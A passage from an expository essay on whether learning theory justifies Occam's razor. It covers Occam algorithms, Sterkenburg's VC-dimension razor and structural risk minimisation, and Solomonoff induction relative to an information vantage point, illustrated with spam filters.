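Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that this leaves out a key element of the definition, which is that the permitted length depends on the length ℓ of the target's description. The permitted length is ℓ^c·m^α, which is never less than ℓ. The target is therefore always among the hypotheses that an Occam algorithm may return, without any similarity assumption, whereas the Anti-Occam algorithm has no such guarantee.

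They also argue that the most complex hypotheses may not exist. In many languages we can lengthen any description by adding steps that do nothing, so there is no longest one. We could count only the shortest description of each hypothesis, but for some classes finding it is NP-hard. Shalizi considers this criticism unfair, because the Anti-Occam algorithms seem well defined to him and depend on the language just as the original Occam algorithms do.

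Herrmann also complains that the theorem proves the wrong direction, because showing that every learnable class has an Occam algorithm would be more interesting than showing that Occam algorithms learn. Keinath-Esmail and Louis answer that Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt proved a partial converse in 1990, which shows that for many kinds of class, being learnable in polynomial time is equivalent to having an Occam algorithm.

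Even so, Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree with Herrmann that the theorem gives no reason to think that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. They quote Judea Pearl, who wrote in 1978 that "[n]o logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility". They defend Occam algorithms as a practical tool for people who know nothing about the target. Such people can start with the shortest descriptions and allow longer ones until the target is included. Keinath-Esmail and Louis concede that any other discrete measure with a lowest value would also work.

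This concession leaves little reason to treat the razor as a guide to truth. The makers could also list all describable filters in an arbitrary order and search from the top, and they would eventually reach every filter. With either order, they need few emails if the target is near the top and many if it is far down, so choosing an order amounts to guessing where the target is.

### A razor for classes

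In an earlier paper also titled *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2024) defends a qualified form of the razor that applies to classes of hypotheses and not to single ones. The measure of simplicity is the VC dimension. Rewriting all the filters in another language may change the length of their descriptions and the number of settings, but it doesn't change the VC dimension, because the class still produces the same patterns of labels. Harman and Kulkarni preferred to call the VC dimension an alternative to simplicity, because the class of sine curves has only one setting but an infinite VC dimension.

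Sterkenburg argues that we should keep the class simple. Only then can we be sure that empirical risk reflects true risk and that ERM finds nearly the best filter in the class, and we should want to be sure of these things. Taken to the extreme, this advice leads to a class with a single filter, for which the guarantees are excellent but there is nothing to learn. How simple to make the class therefore depends on what the makers know about spam, and on how small a class they can choose and still expect it to contain a good filter.

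Sterkenburg's second paper deals with makers who know too little to settle on a small class. They can use *structural risk minimisation*. They write down a sequence of classes with increasing VC dimensions, give each a share of δ, and choose the filter with the lowest sum of empirical risk and the added term for its class. A filter from a richer class is chosen only if its lower empirical risk makes up for its larger term. Sterkenburg proves that plain ERM can't provide the same kind of guarantee for any class of infinite VC dimension. For any filter h in such a class and every large enough m, an opponent can take 2m emails that the class shatters and, each time one arrives, give it h's label with probability two thirds and the other label otherwise. ERM fits the wrong labels in the sample too, and with probability above 1/45 its true risk is at least 1/48 higher than that of h.

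The philosopher John Norton argues that preferring simple hypotheses helps only when the truth happens to be simple in the chosen sense. On his view, "simplicity" is then just a name for background facts about the subject, and any justification of it is circular. Sterkenburg replies that the makers have much to gain and little to lose from this preference. Suppose they have 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100, and every class gets an equal share of δ = 0.05. In the simplified formula that Sterkenburg uses, the added term is proportional to √(100 + ln 20) for ERM on the largest class and to √(d + ln 100 + ln 20) for structural risk minimisation, where d is the VC dimension of the smallest class that contains the best filter.

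| VC dimension of the smallest class with the best filter | Added term, compared with ERM on the largest class |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 25 | 56% |
| 50 | 75% |
| 75 | 90% |
| 100 | 102% |

Makers who are unlucky end up with a term only 2% larger, but that doesn't help if ERM's guarantee was already too weak to use. Sterkenburg adds that makers can tell from the outcome whether they were lucky. If the chosen filter comes from a small class, its empirical risk is a good guide to its true risk. If it comes from one of the largest, their sequence of classes was probably a bad choice and they should reconsider it.

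This answers Norton's charge of circularity, because the strategy makes sense even for makers who doubt that the truth is simple. But the table would be the same for a sequence of scrambled classes with the same VC dimensions, so the argument gives a reason to penalise classes according to their size but no reason to expect natural classes to do better than scrambled ones. Sterkenburg accepts, for example, that the theory does not imply that we should always prefer straight lines to quadratic curves. The 2026 paper also leaves open what follows from deep learning, where very rich classes can work well without an explicit penalty.

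### Short programs, given what one already knows

Ebtekar and colleagues propose a bias and argue that nobody in our position could do much better with another. The bias comes from *Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. It combines the predictions of all possible computer programs, giving a program of n bits a weight of 2^(−n). Each program assigns a probability to the next symbol in a sequence, and its loss is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the symbol that occurred.

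The combined predictor gives any sequence at least w times the probability that a program of weight w gives it. Its total loss therefore exceeds the program's by at most log₂(1/w), which is the program's length in bits. For a 1,000-bit program, the excess is at most 1,000 bits, however long the sequence. The bound holds for every sequence, even one chosen by an opponent, so it doesn't need the i.i.d. assumption. But like ERM's guarantee, it is relative, so if no short program predicts the data well, the combined predictor may not either.

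The main objection is that a program's length depends on the language. A program of 1,000 bits in one language may take one bit in another. Ebtekar and colleagues concede that any weighting amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some language, so that "simplicity" can mean any preference we like.

They reply by giving up on absolute simplicity and measuring length relative to an *information vantage point*, meaning everything the predictor's user can already look up. A description of the text of *Hamlet* is long if we have to write out the whole play, shorter if the reader has software to decompress it, and only a few words if the reader knows where to find a copy. A program may likewise use any software, data or programming language that its user has. The choice of language then matters little, because a short reference is enough to make any of the user's languages available.

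Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a rival can beat this predictor only by about the amount of information about the data that the rival's code contains and the vantage point lacks, and that no short program can be expected to create such information. A rival that does much better must therefore have had part of the answer in advance. In their example with the numbers 0 to 18, we can easily write a program that settles on f(x) = x after the first of the three observations. To write one that settles equally early on the odd cubic that also fits all three, we would have to build in information equivalent to the data.

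This answers a different question from Hume's. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can be sure the predictions will be accurate. Their theorem shows only that no realistic alternative would be much better. That still goes further than ERM's guarantee, because it compares against every method we could actually use, not just the members of one class.

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, because some programs never finish and no general procedure can tell which. For every predictor that a computer can run, another that is about as fast can beat it by an unlimited margin. Keinath-Esmail and Louis cite Sven Neth's argument (2023) that practical predictions require computable approximations, but the usual answer to the language objection works only for the ideal version, which no computer can run.

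The theorem also covers only the logarithmic loss, which lets a predictor hedge by giving probabilities near one half. If the predictor must commit to an answer and we count its errors, an opponent can construct a sequence on which the ideal predictor gets every symbol wrong, even though either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that constructing such a sequence requires the uncomputable predictor itself, so it is unlikely to arise naturally, and they leave a bound for other losses to future work. The spam filter's 200 errors in 10,000 are such a count, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.
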